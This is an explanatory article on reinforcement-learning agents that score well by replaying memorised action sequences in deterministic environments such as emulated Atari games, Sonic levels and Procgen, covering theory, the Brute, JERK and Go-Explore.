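# Reinforcement learners that ignore their observations by exploiting environment determinism

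## What it means for an agent to ignore its observations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, which actions earn it the most reward. At every step the program receives some information about its surroundings, but in some environments it can do well without using it. The Atari 2600 game Bowling, when run on an emulator, starts in exactly the same way every time, and the same button presses at the same moments always knock down the same pins. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) converted a neural network that had learned to play Bowling into a small machine of states and transitions, and found that its choices did not depend on the screen at all. The network ran through an opening series of moves and then cycled through a fixed loop of button presses. A network for Freeway, a game about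 crossing a busy road, pressed Up at every step. The Freeway strategy is obvious from a list of the agent's actions, but the Bowling strategy is hard to spot by watching the game.

A high score from such an agent shows that it has found a sequence of presses that works, but not that it can bowl.

### The basic terms

The *agent* is the program that acts, and its *environment* is whatever it acts on. The *state* is everything about the environment at a given moment that bears on what can happen next. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, which usually contains less than the full state. It might be a screen image, a robot's sensor reading, or the output of a software tool that a language model has called. Research on Atari games usually uses the Arcade Learning Environment, whose documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, lists three possible observations: the colour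 picture of 210 by 160 pixels that a human player would see, a grey version of it, or the console's 128 bytes of memory. A single picture leaves out parts of the state, such as which way a ball is moving, but the memory leaves out very little. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, note that the memory and the joystick inputs together are enough to work out the next state.

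After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, which is a number. One run from reset to finish is an *episode*. On Atari, an episode often lasts until the player loses the last life, and the score is the sum of its rewards. The sequence of observations, actions and rewards in one episode is a *trajectory*.

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. In its general form, it can use everything that has happened so far. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, write it as π(aₜ | hₜ), the probability of action aₜ given the history hₜ = (o₀, a₀, r₀, …, oₜ), where o, a and r stand for observations, actions and rewards. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, so it doesn't favour a policy that uses the observations over one that ignores them if both have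 the same expected total reward.

Whether that can happen depends on the environment. In a *deterministic* environment, such as a maze with fixed walls, the same start and the same actions always produce the same outcome. In a *stochastic* environment, chance also affects the outcome. Li and colleagues give the example of a frozen lake, where an agent stepping in one direction sometimes slides into a neighbouring square.

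An *open-loop policy* depends only on the time step, so it replays a fixed sequence of actions. A *closed-loop policy* depends on what the agent observes. Open-loop policies are easier to find. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that they need one action per time step, whereas a closed-loop policy needs one for every state the system might reach. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) gives an example in which a fixed sequence is not enough. A short route has an obstacle in either its left or its right passage, so "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" both sometimes fail. Only a plan with a condition (enter, then take whichever passage is open) works every time. If the obstacle were always on the left, the condition would be unnecessary. In general, when an environment is deterministic and has a single starting state, the best fixed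 sequence scores as well as the best policy.

The term "open-loop" is used in different ways. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls a policy open-loop if it chooses all its actions from the initial input, and Li and colleagues do the same, writing it as π(aₜ | o₀). *Lights out* (2023) uses the term for a controller that observes, takes several actions, and observes again. Machado and colleagues use it to mean simply memorising an action sequence. Their narrow sense is worth keeping because an agent that receives even one observation at the start can do things that an agent that observes nothing cannot.

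### Why emulated games repeat themselves

A computer program given the same inputs does the same thing each time, unless something outside it interferes. Its "random" numbers normally come from a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that turns a starting value, called the seed, into a long stream of numbers with no visible pattern. The same seed always produces the same stream.

Atari 2600 games commonly generated pseudo-random numbers with a linear-feedback shift register. This is a row of bits that shifts by one place at each call and fills the gap with a combination of bits already in the row. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that programmers had to write the seed into the cartridge. A fixed seed alone would have given every player the same game every time, so programmers drew from the register once per frame, including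 on the title screen. Players vary in how long they take to press start, so the register has moved on by an unpredictable number of steps when play begins. Other games drew on the player's actions during play. Hausknecht and Stone name Adventure, in which a bat steals items and hides them around the map, and River Raid, which has less predictable enemies, as notable users of pseudo-random numbers.

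In accousticguitar's forum thread *Do emulators nullify randomization routines* (2007), a programmer posting as TROGDOR explained that the maze in the game Hunt the Wumpus depends on when the player starts. The console shows sixty frames a second, and a player who waits 600 frames before starting gets a completely different maze from one who waits 601. TROGDOR also noted that a player who holds the button down while the machine powers up gets the same first maze every time. A computer agent is in much the same position as that player. Its timing doesn't vary as a person's does, so if its policy picks the same action in the same situation, each new game runs exactly like the last.

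Machado and colleagues write that the original console had no source of entropy (outside randomness), which is perhaps slightly too strong, since contributors to the forum thread report that some cartridges, including Berzerk, read a hardware chip at power-on to get a varying seed. They add that emulators of the time reproduced this only in some cases. This makes little difference for research, because Machado and colleagues describe the emulated dynamics as deterministic in almost all games, with every episode starting from the same state. Researchers have since added randomness, for instance with a random wait at the start (no-op starts) or by occasionally repeating the agent's previous action (sticky actions). The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* lists sticky actions as on by default since version 0.5.0.

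Games outside Atari can be deterministic too. In Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game, the player's input influences the random-number generator, so seemingly random events such as wild encounters and critical hits become deterministic if the player behaves deterministically, according to *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025). Speedrunners, who compete to finish games in the shortest time, routinely exploit this. Pleines and colleagues think a trained agent might also learn the exact button presses that make a strong Pokémon appear and catch it on the first attempt, but they do not report seeing this. Their own agents sampled actions from a probability distribution, which would tend to disrupt any such sequence.

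Sometimes a fixed sequence of actions is the goal. In the offline setting of *SpeedrunBench* (2026), a language-model agent takes its best recorded run of a game level, edits it, and plays it again to check whether the edit helped, much as a human speedrunner would. No one treats the resulting run as evidence of general skill at the game. A fixed sequence is a problem when researchers want an agent that responds to its observations and can't tell from the score whether it does so or only replays memorized actions.

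### Blind replay, recognition and lookup

Several behaviours go by the name of ignoring observations, and they differ in how much the agent looks.

The Bowling and Freeway networks choose actions based only on elapsed time, which is open-loop control in the narrow sense. They would take the same actions if their screens were blacked out.

Blind replay stops working once training includes several different levels, because no single sequence of actions suits them all. An agent can then look just long enough to recognise which level it is in and replay the sequence that suits it. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) explains this exactly by treating a training level as an *instance*, a fixed function that takes a sequence of actions and returns the states, observations and rewards that follow. An instance can be drawn as a tree in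 which every sequence of actions leads to one node. If there is only one instance, the actions taken so far determine the node, and observations add nothing. If there are several, the agent needs observations only until it has worked out which tree it is in. The agent's experience comes to resemble the real rules of the game only as the number of levels grows. Under those rules, what happens next depends on the current state and not on the level.

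In CoinRun, a platform game used to study generalisation, an agent might recognise a training level by its background theme, or because it is the only one with two enemies before the first platform. Bertran and colleagues compare the resulting policy to a speedrunner who knows every hazard in advance, and contrast it with the careful play of someone seeing the level for the first time. They also prove that a policy relying only on a general estimate of the game's state can score worse on the training levels than one that identifies the level. The reward itself therefore favours recognising levels, and better exploration would not change that.

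Lookup is harder to define. Here the agent reads every observation, but it has learned what to do only along the trajectories it followed in training, so it in effect uses each observation to look up its place on a familiar route. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (Green, Xing et al., 2026) reports a case from drone racing. Its single-track policies receive the drone's orientation and velocity at every step, along with the relative position of the next two gates. The researchers tested a policy trained on a figure-of-eight course by adding one gate on the path the drone already flew, so the drone didn't need to change course. It cleared the new gate, then lost stability and crashed. Another policy, moved to an unfamiliar track, turned the wrong way at the first gate because its training track had required that turn.

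Green and colleagues conclude that such policies "effectively memorize a single trajectory". The wrong turn does look like replay, but the crash is evidence against blind replay. A policy that chose its actions only by elapsed time would have flown the same path as before, despite the extra gate. This policy responded to its observations, but badly, because the extra gate produced readings that it had never received at that point on the course.

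Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, found something similar without changing the environment. They trained ten agents with each of several algorithms to control simulated robots, then started each agent from the middle of another agent's successful run. On Humanoid, a two-legged body that has to keep its balance, agents trained with the widely used algorithm PPO failed 3.9% of the time in ordinary tests and 81.6% of the time when they took over from other PPO agents. On the four-legged Ant, the figures were about 1% and 3.5%, presumably because four legs are harder to topple. Lan and colleagues suspect that the agents memorise actions for the limited set of states they have met. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit another. Each agent settles into its own posture, and a controller that responds sensibly to small wobbles around one posture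 may still be unable to recover from another agent's. The difference between memorising actions and being competent in a narrow range of states is one of degree.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of this subject often conflate three claims: that a task can be solved without observations, that a particular agent solves it that way, and that the agent fails when conditions change. Each needs different evidence. A single fixed sequence of actions that scores well is enough to establish the first, and no trained network is needed. The second requires examining the agent itself, by altering its inputs or analyzing the network's internals. The third requires changing the conditions and measuring the agent's performance.

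An agent that scores well while playing blind proves that its task permits blind play, but whether a task permits blind play, whether an agent ignores its observations and whether its policy is brittle can't otherwise be inferred from one another. The Farama Foundation's documentation states that agents can reach state-of-the-art scores on Atari by memorising actions "while completely ignoring observations". This is a fact about the games and doesn't show what any given agent has learned from them. Machado and colleagues contrast "brittle, open-loop solutions" with "robust, closed-loop solutions". The pairing is reasonable for most Atari games, but the Freeway policy that only ever presses Up is entirely open-loop, and Hausknecht and Stone note that randomly repeating actions has no effect on a policy with a single action. *Lights out* describes a case where not looking is an advantage. If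 the lights go off in a hallway, the right way to walk has not changed, so a controller that carries on with its planned steps gets through, while one that consults the darkened image at every step may not. Similarly, the racing drone failed because it was reading its observations.

The same distinctions apply to language models, where the model is the policy and the text it writes is its actions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to score well on a reward model, a second model fitted to people's preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the language model is rewarded when a program confirms that its answer is correct, for instance by running the code it wrote. In a single-turn task, the prompt is the only observation from outside the model, so playing blind would mean giving an answer that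 does not depend on the prompt. The prompt also changes from one episode to the next, a kind of variation that the Bowling emulator never supplied.

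## When ignoring observations is optimal, and what it costs when conditions vary

If every episode starts in the same state and every action has a fixed result, an agent loses nothing by ignoring its observations.

### Why a fixed sequence is enough

Suppose an episode starts in state s₀ and lasts T steps. A rule f gives the next state, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), and a rule r gives the reward, r(sₜ, aₜ). Let u be any sequence of T actions. The starting state and the first action determine s₁, then s₁ and the second action determine s₂, and so on. So u determines every state and reward, and therefore the total reward, R(u).

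Now take any policy π, including one that sees everything, remembers everything and sometimes acts at random. In each episode it produces some sequence u and scores R(u), whatever its reasons for choosing those actions. If it produces u with probability P(u), its expected score is

J(π) = Σ P(u) R(u), summed over all sequences u.

J(π) is an average of the scores of fixed action sequences, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it, so at least one fixed sequence scores J(π) or more. This is also true for the best policy, so some fixed sequence matches its score. To replay that sequence, an agent only needs to count the steps.

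The argument holds whatever the agent can see, even if its observations are noisy or partial, but it requires both a fixed start and deterministic transitions. If the start varies or chance affects the transitions, the same sequence scores differently in different episodes. A policy can then beat every fixed sequence by using its observations to match its actions to the episode, which is the only way observations can raise the score.

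The proof shows that a good sequence exists, but not that an algorithm can find it. With 15 possible actions, there are more than 10¹¹⁷ sequences of 100 steps. An algorithm may need observations to search that space even if the sequence it finds doesn't use them. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* describes algorithms that observe the state throughout training while learning a fixed sequence of actions for swinging a pendulum upright. The finished controller runs without observations, which is enough for this task if nothing disturbs the pendulum.

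### What looking is worth

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) reproduces a small example from a textbook by Kochenderfer and colleagues in which only one transition is random. There are nine states, and the agent moves twice, going up or down each time. Going down first leads to a reward of 20 whatever happens next. Going up first leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one of them, going up gives a reward of 30 and going down gives nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed.

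| Plan | Score at first junction | Score at second junction | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, then up | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Up, then down | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Down, then either | 20 (no junction) | 20 (no junction) | 20 |
| Up, then look and choose | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The best fixed plan earns 20, while a policy that checks its observation after the first step earns 30. The blind planner also makes the wrong first move, going down because going up is worth only 15 to an agent that can't observe afterwards. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* makes the same point about its blocked passage, where being able to choose later changes the value of entering the short route. Many planners work out a fixed sequence, take its first step, and then plan again from wherever they are. Murphy notes that replanning often reduces the harm, but here it comes too late because the planner has already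 gone down.

The *value of feedback* is the difference between the best score of any policy and the best score of any fixed sequence:

value of feedback = max J(π) − max J(u).

The gap between the best return with observations and the best return from a fixed action sequence is never negative, because an agent that observes can still follow the fixed sequence. The gap is 10 in the example and zero under the conditions of the proof. If going up led to the first junction 90% of the time, "up, then up" would earn 27 and the gap would be only 3. Researchers can estimate the gap by training agents with and without observations, as they have done in StarCraft.

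Small uncertainties can add up over a long episode. If each step carries a 1% chance of a surprise that ruins the plan, a blind agent gets through 500 steps about 0.7% of the time. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) gives exact worst-case bounds for agents that look, commit to several actions, and look again. It measures risk by ε, the most that the probability of any outcome can change when a reacting agent's actions are replayed blind. In a deterministic environment, ε is zero and committing loses no reward. With rewards of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward is at most 100. If ε is 0.01 and the agent commits to ten actions at a time, the paper's formula shows that the best such agent can fall about 9.5 short of the best agent that looks at every step.

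They also identify a problem with learning from recorded runs. An action sequence may have a perfect record only because the agent that produced it was responding to its observations. In Murphy's example, an agent goes "up, up" or "up, down" depending on the junction, and earns 30 every time. Someone reading its log would value both sequences at 30, but each earns 15 when replayed without regard to the junction.

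Feedback has value only when there is randomness, but randomness doesn't guarantee that it has value. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares controllers for a system continually disturbed by random noise. In the classical version of this problem, the advantage of feedback grows in proportion to the length of the run. The paper then considers a sensor whose reading is the state multiplied by the action, plus noise, so a small action yields almost no information. If the readings are weak enough, no policy beats the best fixed sequence of actions by more than a constant amount, however long the run.

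When the readings are somewhat stronger, their benefit depends on how the controller uses them. The standard controller treats its best estimate of the state as if it were true. When that estimate is small, it acts gently, learns little, and gains only a constant amount over blind control. A controller that occasionally accepts a larger penalty to get a clear reading gains an advantage that keeps growing. So if an observing agent barely outscores a blind one, observations may be of little use in the task, or the agent may be gathering or using them poorly.

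### Recognising a level takes very few bits

An agent trained on several deterministic levels needs its observations only until it knows which action sequence to replay, and that takes very little information. One yes-or-no answer can halve the list of candidate levels, so identifying one of N levels takes at most log₂ N bits on average, or 6.64 bits for 100 levels. The agent needs less information if some levels are more common than others, or if several share a best sequence.

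In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 200 levels of each game in Procgen, a set of computer-generated games for testing generalisation. Identifying one of 200 levels takes under 8 bits. The agents' images were 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, so each one holds about 98,000 bits at the usual 8 bits per colour value.

Doubling the number of levels makes recognition only slightly harder, since the agent needs just one more bit to identify the level, but it also doubles the number of action sequences the agent has to store. Even so, storing a 500-step sequence for each of 200 levels takes about 49 kilobytes with Procgen's 15 actions. Multiple levels become an obstacle to memorisation only when there are far more than 200, or when the agent can't tell them apart early enough.

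Randomness during an episode makes it harder to memorize action sequences and to choose the right one from the first image. *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) uses a standard device that treats a random environment as a mixture of deterministic ones, each described by a string of b random bits. An environment that flips one coin per step for 1,000 steps is then equivalent to a mixture of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic levels. No agent can store an action sequence for each, and the first image can't show coin flips that haven't happened yet.

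### Why training doesn't favour the agent that reacts

Reward depends only on the states an agent visits. If two policies take the same actions along the same route, they earn the same reward, even if one would recover from a push and the other would walk into a wall. Training data from that route alone can't distinguish them, so which policy the agent learns must depend on something other than reward, such as which is easier for the network to represent.

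Exploration can train an agent to use its observations even when the environment is deterministic. Random actions often take the agent off its route, and it earns more reward if it can use its observations to find its way back. This incentive weakens as the agent takes fewer random actions.

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) uses the term *policy confounding* for cases where an agent relies on correlations created by its own habits. Its main example is a maze in which the agent sees a green or purple signal in the first cell and must reach the goal of the same colour. The agent gains 1 point for reaching the right goal, loses 1 for reaching the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each step. It sees its location at every step but the signal only once, so at first it has to remember the colour. Once it always takes one path after green and another after purple, it can infer the signal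 from its location. It can then forget the signal without losing any reward.

This agent still looks at its location but ignores one piece of information that its own routine made redundant. Suau and colleagues prove that an agent never needs more variables to predict what happens under its own policy than it needs in general, and sometimes needs fewer. They explain several earlier findings this way, including the relay experiments of Lan and colleagues, in which a simulated robot may have inferred from its posture how far through the run it was. A follow-up, *Breaking Habits* (2025), distinguishes this failure from the more familiar one in which the environment itself changes. This agent fails in states that were always possible in its training environment but that it had stopped visiting.

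### A limited set of levels hides part of the task

Recognising each training level is the best strategy on those levels, but an agent can't recognise a level it has never seen. Ghosh and colleagues describe a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. With enough practice it reads the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so it learns to use the map. If it then misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows would have worked better.

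The map always shows where the otters are, so the task is fully observable in the usual sense. But the robot's limited training has left it unsure how to read the map, which for the robot is equivalent to not being able to see the enclosure. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observed Markov decision process, is a task in which the agent can't see everything that matters. "Epistemic" means that the hidden part comes from the agent's own ignorance.

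After training, many sets of rules remain consistent with what the agent has experienced, some more probable than others. Ghosh and colleagues define an imaginary task in which each episode runs entirely under one of these sets, drawn according to its probability. The agent sees the current state but not which rules are in force. They prove that a policy's expected score in this task equals its expected score on new levels, provided that the probabilities start from a correct prior.

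An agent facing hidden rules should learn from what happens during the episode. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate this with a guessing game built from pictures of clothing. The agent sees one picture and guesses its category, losing a point for each wrong guess, until it is right or has guessed 20 times. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action. When its first guess on a new picture was wrong, the agent repeated that guess until the episode ended. This flaw had not reduced its reward in training, because a policy that names every picture correctly on the first try never needs a second guess.

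Suppose the agent is 90% sure of one label and gives another the remaining 10%. If it keeps repeating the first label, it loses an average of 2 points, because one time in ten it is wrong 20 times. If it switches after a mistake, it loses an average of 0.1. An agent that can't remember its guesses does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of its beliefs. Here, it should choose the likelier label three times as often as the other, not nine times, and it loses about 0.6 points on average.

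Ghosh and colleagues prove that methods that add randomness to every choice, without regard to what the agent is unsure about, can still do arbitrarily badly. They also show that a policy can be optimal under almost every plausible set of rules and still be a poor choice. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 in 99% of cases and −100 in the rest. Always taking it loses 0.01 per step on average, which is worse than choosing at random between taking it and doing nothing.

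One method trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises disagreement between them. On new Procgen levels, it beat PPO in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. When PPO trained on only 50 levels of the Maze game, its score on new levels fell below that of the untrained, random policy.

### The case for using fewer bits

Eysenbach and colleagues think it is good for an agent to use little information from its environment. A car may receive millions of bits from its camera, but it needs only a few bits about its position to stay in its lane. An agent that uses more information than it needs can come to depend on irrelevant details and may fail when those details change or the sensor cuts out.

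A method called robust predictable control penalizes the agent for *mutual information*, the number of bits that its internal representation reveals about the states it passes through. The agent predicts its next representation from the current one and its action, and the penalty covers only the information that the prediction missed. The agent can reduce the penalty by predicting better or by staying in situations that are easy to predict. In a driving simulation, agents with a tight limit on this information overtook less often and left more room behind the car in front.

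These compressed policies performed better than the alternatives when conditions changed. When Eysenbach and colleagues randomly deleted observations from two simulated running robots, the compressed policies kept more of their reward as the share of missing observations grew. When an adversary disturbed a four-legged robot, agents using 3 bits or more per observation flipped over, while agents using fewer stayed upright. The compressed policies also did better when the robot's body was heavier or had less friction. However, they earned less reward in training, which Eysenbach and colleagues think is probably unavoidable.

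The cautious driver uses little information from its observations because it has given up some reward to stay where its predictions hold, and its long following distance remains useful when another car does something unexpected. A blind Atari agent, by contrast, uses little because its emulator never varies, so it has no such safety margin. The two approaches to generalisation also overlap. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that limiting an agent's information may help by making it practise under partial observability.

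Counting the bits an agent takes from its observations can't by itself distinguish good compression from memorisation. An agent that recognises one of 100 levels and then replays a sequence of actions needs less than 7 bits for the whole episode. In one experiment, Eysenbach and colleagues allowed a walking robot 0.3 bits per observation, which over 100 steps is enough to tell a billion levels apart. On a small, fixed set of levels, penalising information use could favour recognition and replay, because everything after the first few observations is predictable.

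The theoretical guarantees don't rule out a large loss of return when conditions vary. Under one of them, if a policy uses C bits of information from its observations per episode, replacing those observations with its own predictions lowers its return by at most √(C/2) times the largest possible return. At 2 bits, this bound equals the largest possible return, so the policy could lose everything, and recognising one of 100 levels takes more than 2 bits.

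Under the other guarantee, which concerns generalisation, the probability that a policy's score on a training level differs from its average over all levels by more than ε is at most (C + 1)/(2bε² − 1). Taken literally, this fails for memorised sequences. In a game that rewards correct guesses of 100 hidden coin flips, an agent trained on one fixed set of flips can learn to guess them all without reading its observations, so C is zero, but it gets about half right on fresh flips. The formula gives a probability of about 3% that the share of correct guesses differs by more than 0.4, although such a difference is certain. The theorem that Eysenbach and colleagues apply, by Bassily and colleagues, limits how much a learner retains from its training data. An agent that memorises a sequence retains a great deal, even though it reads nothing while replaying it.

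### The same task, learned in two ways

To find out what agents learn in the coloured-signal maze, Suau and colleagues tested them at intervals during training in a version where a patch of ice pushed them from one path to the other. An agent that remembered the signal could still reach the right goal, but one that relied on its location would head for the wrong one.

Agents trained with PPO at first improved on both the ordinary maze and the icy one, but their scores on the icy maze fell once they settled on a route. DQN agents kept performing optimally on both. PPO learns only from its latest runs, whereas DQN also learns from a store of older ones, which include many wrong turns from early in training. When Suau and colleagues cut that store from 100,000 steps to 10,000, the DQN agents also began to fail on the icy maze.

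More variety in training helped. DQN with the small replay buffer recovered when 10% of its actions stayed random, and PPO performed well when the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. The same noise wasn't enough in another maze, where the agent had to remember whether it had picked up a key. These environments are tiny, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic ones.

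In the coloured-signal maze, one bit is enough to choose the right path, and an agent that then follows that path without using further observations gets the best possible score. This is true for both PPO and DQN, so the theory can't predict which of them will forget the signal.

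## Algorithms built to memorise action sequences

Although the number of possible action sequences is enormous, several simple programs find ones that score well. Each program shows that a memorised sequence can score well in a game, regardless of how other agents play it.

### The Brute

Machado and colleagues fully describe the Brute, an algorithm that some of them wrote to exploit the Arcade Learning Environment. It depends on every game starting in the same state and running deterministically. This is partly a design choice, because resetting an Atari emulator can leave its timers and memory in different conditions, and the environment contains code that forces a single starting configuration. The Brute also relies on one button press rarely mattering much in Atari games if the agent keeps pursuing the same goal.

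The Brute records its games as a tree. The root is the start of the game, and each branch is an action followed by the resulting screen and reward, so each node represents a complete history of what the agent has done and seen. Because the environment is deterministic, the program needs to try an action only once at a node to learn where it leads, and it can return to any node by repeating the same actions from the start. In a random environment, it would have to try each action many times.

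When a game ends, the Brute works backwards from the last step to the first, updating the value of each action it took. The value of action a after history h is

q(h, a) = r + max q(h′, b), taken over all next actions b,

where r is the reward and h′ is the longer history that results. Untried actions have a value of minus infinity, so they never win the maximum while a tried one is available. The value at the root is then the best score from any game so far. It may be too low, because a better continuation may be untried, but it can't be too high, because the Brute can replay the presses that earned it.

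In the next game, the Brute replays its best sequence, with a small chance of a random action at each step. The chance shrinks as visits to a node accumulate. Different parts of the paper give different formulas for it, which put it at about 0.7% and 0.07% after 1,000 visits. Once a random action takes the game off the recorded tree, every later action is untried. The Brute breaks ties at random, so it plays randomly until the game ends. If that game beats the record, the Brute replays its sequence instead.

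The Brute does store the screens, but on a deterministic emulator it would behave identically if every one were blank.

Machado and colleagues compared it with DQN and with Sarsa(λ), an older method that here estimated each action's value from hand-designed features of the screen. Each algorithm played for 50 million frames without added noise. The scores are averages over the last 100 games of training.

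| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 4,173 | 3,501 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 723 | 673 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 2,098 | 4,687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 1,340 | 1,397 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 32.1 | 32.2 |

The Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on two games and far less on the other three. But Bellemare and colleagues (2015), whom Machado and colleagues cite, had earlier reported that it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games under a different evaluation protocol.

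The Brute's low score on Freeway is surprising, because a chicken that only walks up crosses the road repeatedly. The game gives a point only for a complete crossing, and random presses move the chicken down about as often as up, so the Brute's search almost never finds a crossing to build on. A low score from the Brute is therefore not evidence that a game requires observations.

### Agents that look only every few seconds

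Machado and colleagues cite a second paper, *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari* (Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2015), as showing that agents can exploit determinism by memorising, but it is weaker evidence. Braylan and colleagues evolved neural networks that received the positions of on-screen objects, chose an action, and held it for a set number of frames before observing the game again. They tried skipping 0, 20, 60 and 180 frames. At 60 frames a second, an agent that skips 180 frames observes the game once every three seconds and makes fewer than 280 decisions in the longest game allowed.

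The best frame skip for Seaquest was 180 frames. For Space Invaders it was 60, which scored 1,912, compared with 581 for DQN and 1,481 for an earlier evolved agent that could act on every frame. The 1,912 averages the best single game from each of five training runs, whereas DQN's 581 is its average score, so the comparison favours the evolved networks. Long skips worked poorly in Pong and Breakout, as one would expect of games about hitting a ball, and Breakout agents that skipped 180 frames always scored zero.

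*An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the same pattern for reinforcement learning algorithms on many Atari games, again with gaps as long as 180 frames. Braylan and colleagues suggest that holding an action makes exploration broader and leaves the network fewer situations to learn about. So algorithms can play these games well with very little feedback. But the networks received the screen at every decision, and nobody checked whether their choices depended on it.

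### JERK and Sonic the Hedgehog

Replaying memorised actions can also work despite some noise. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018), in *Gotta Learn Fast*, built a benchmark from 58 levels of the Sonic the Hedgehog games to test whether practice on some levels helps on others. Because scripted solutions do well in deterministic environments, they added randomness by giving each action a 25% chance of starting one frame late. One of their baselines, a short script called JERK ("Just Enough Retained Knowledge"), ignores the screen and uses only the reward.

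JERK explores by running right for 100 steps at a time, about seven seconds, and jumping occasionally. If the reward hasn't grown in that time, it runs left for 70 steps, again with jumps, and then goes right again. After each exploratory game it saves the button presses up to the moment of highest total reward. At the start of training it replays its best saved sequence in a quarter of its games. This share rises steadily, and from three-quarters of the way through training it only replays. Because of the noise, it keeps a running average of each sequence's reward, so a sequence that worked once by luck soon stops ranking as the best.

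| Algorithm | Mean score on the 11 test levels |
|---|---|
| PPO | 1,489 |
| JERK | 1,904 |
| Rainbow (an improved DQN) | 2,749 |
| PPO, after practice on the other 47 levels | 3,128 |
| Humans | 7,438 |

JERK beat PPO on seven of the eleven levels and beat Rainbow on four. Nichol and colleagues attribute its lead over PPO to perfect memory and an exploration strategy tailored to the game. The scores are averages over a full one-million-step training run, so faster learning raises them, but JERK was also ahead of PPO at the end of training.

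JERK uses some feedback while it explores. The reward in this benchmark measures how far right Sonic has moved, so it gives the script a rough indication of his position, and the script turns round when the reward stalls. During replay JERK uses no feedback, which may help it tolerate noise, because it carries on with its sequence and a jump that starts a sixtieth of a second late usually still clears the gap. The Brute, whose scores collapse under sticky actions, treats any unfamiliar screen as a new node and starts pressing buttons at random.

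### Go-Explore: find a sequence first, then train a policy

Go-Explore uses determinism to explore, then removes its dependence on determinism through further training. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues designed it for games with rewards so rare that ordinary agents never find them (*First return, then explore*, 2021).

In the *exploration phase*, the program keeps an archive of places it has reached. It shrinks each screen to a coarse image and treats screens with the same coarse image as one place, or *cell*. It then picks a cell, returns there by loading a saved state of the emulator, takes random actions, and adds any new cells to the archive. It stores each cell with the best known sequence of actions for reaching it. The program uses the screen to organise its search, but its output is a fixed sequence of actions.

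In the *robustification phase*, a neural network learns from those sequences as if they were human demonstrations. It learns through a version of the backward algorithm, which starts the agent near the end of a demonstration and moves the starting point earlier as the agent improves. Sticky actions are on throughout, so repeating the exact button presses no longer works reliably.

| Game | Average human | Best earlier algorithm | Stored sequence, no noise | Trained policy, sticky actions |
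|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 11,618 | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall | 6,463 | 0 | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Bowling | 160 | 69 | 247 | 260 |
| Freeway | 30 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 3,906 | 13,385 | 7,588 |
| Venture | 1,187 | 1,916 | 3,074 | 2,281 |

The column of stored sequences is better evidence than the Brute's scores of how well an agent can do without observing the game. Ecoffet and colleagues found sequences that beat the average human on all 55 Atari games they tried and the best existing algorithms on 84% of them, though the sequences only had to work on a noiseless emulator. The Freeway entry also shows that a fixed sequence can match the best learned policies in that game, which the Brute's score left uncertain because the Brute failed to find one.

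On most of the eleven games that went through both phases, the trained policy scored at least as well as the stored sequence despite the noise, partly because the network learned from ten exploration runs and could follow the best of them. The score fell by 43% on Gravitar and 26% on Venture. That is roughly what one would expect if some of the stored score came from precisely timed presses that no policy could reproduce under noise, but Ecoffet and colleagues didn't isolate the cause.

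The scores rose much further when the researchers defined cells by the player's room and position instead of by a shrunken image. The policy for Montezuma's Revenge then averaged 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million, and the policy for Pitfall averaged 102,571 out of a possible 112,000. Without the usual limit of 400,000 frames, one Montezuma agent often passed 40 million points after about 58 hours of continuous play, which is hard to explain as replay of a memorised sequence.

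Go-Explore also worked in a simulation of a robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it on a chosen shelf, which was sometimes behind a latched door. PPO received no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found successful sequences for all four shelves, and the policies trained from them succeeded in 99% of trials. A later version returns to cells by running a policy instead of loading a saved state, so it can also handle randomness during exploration.

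### Search and replay in ARC-AGI-3

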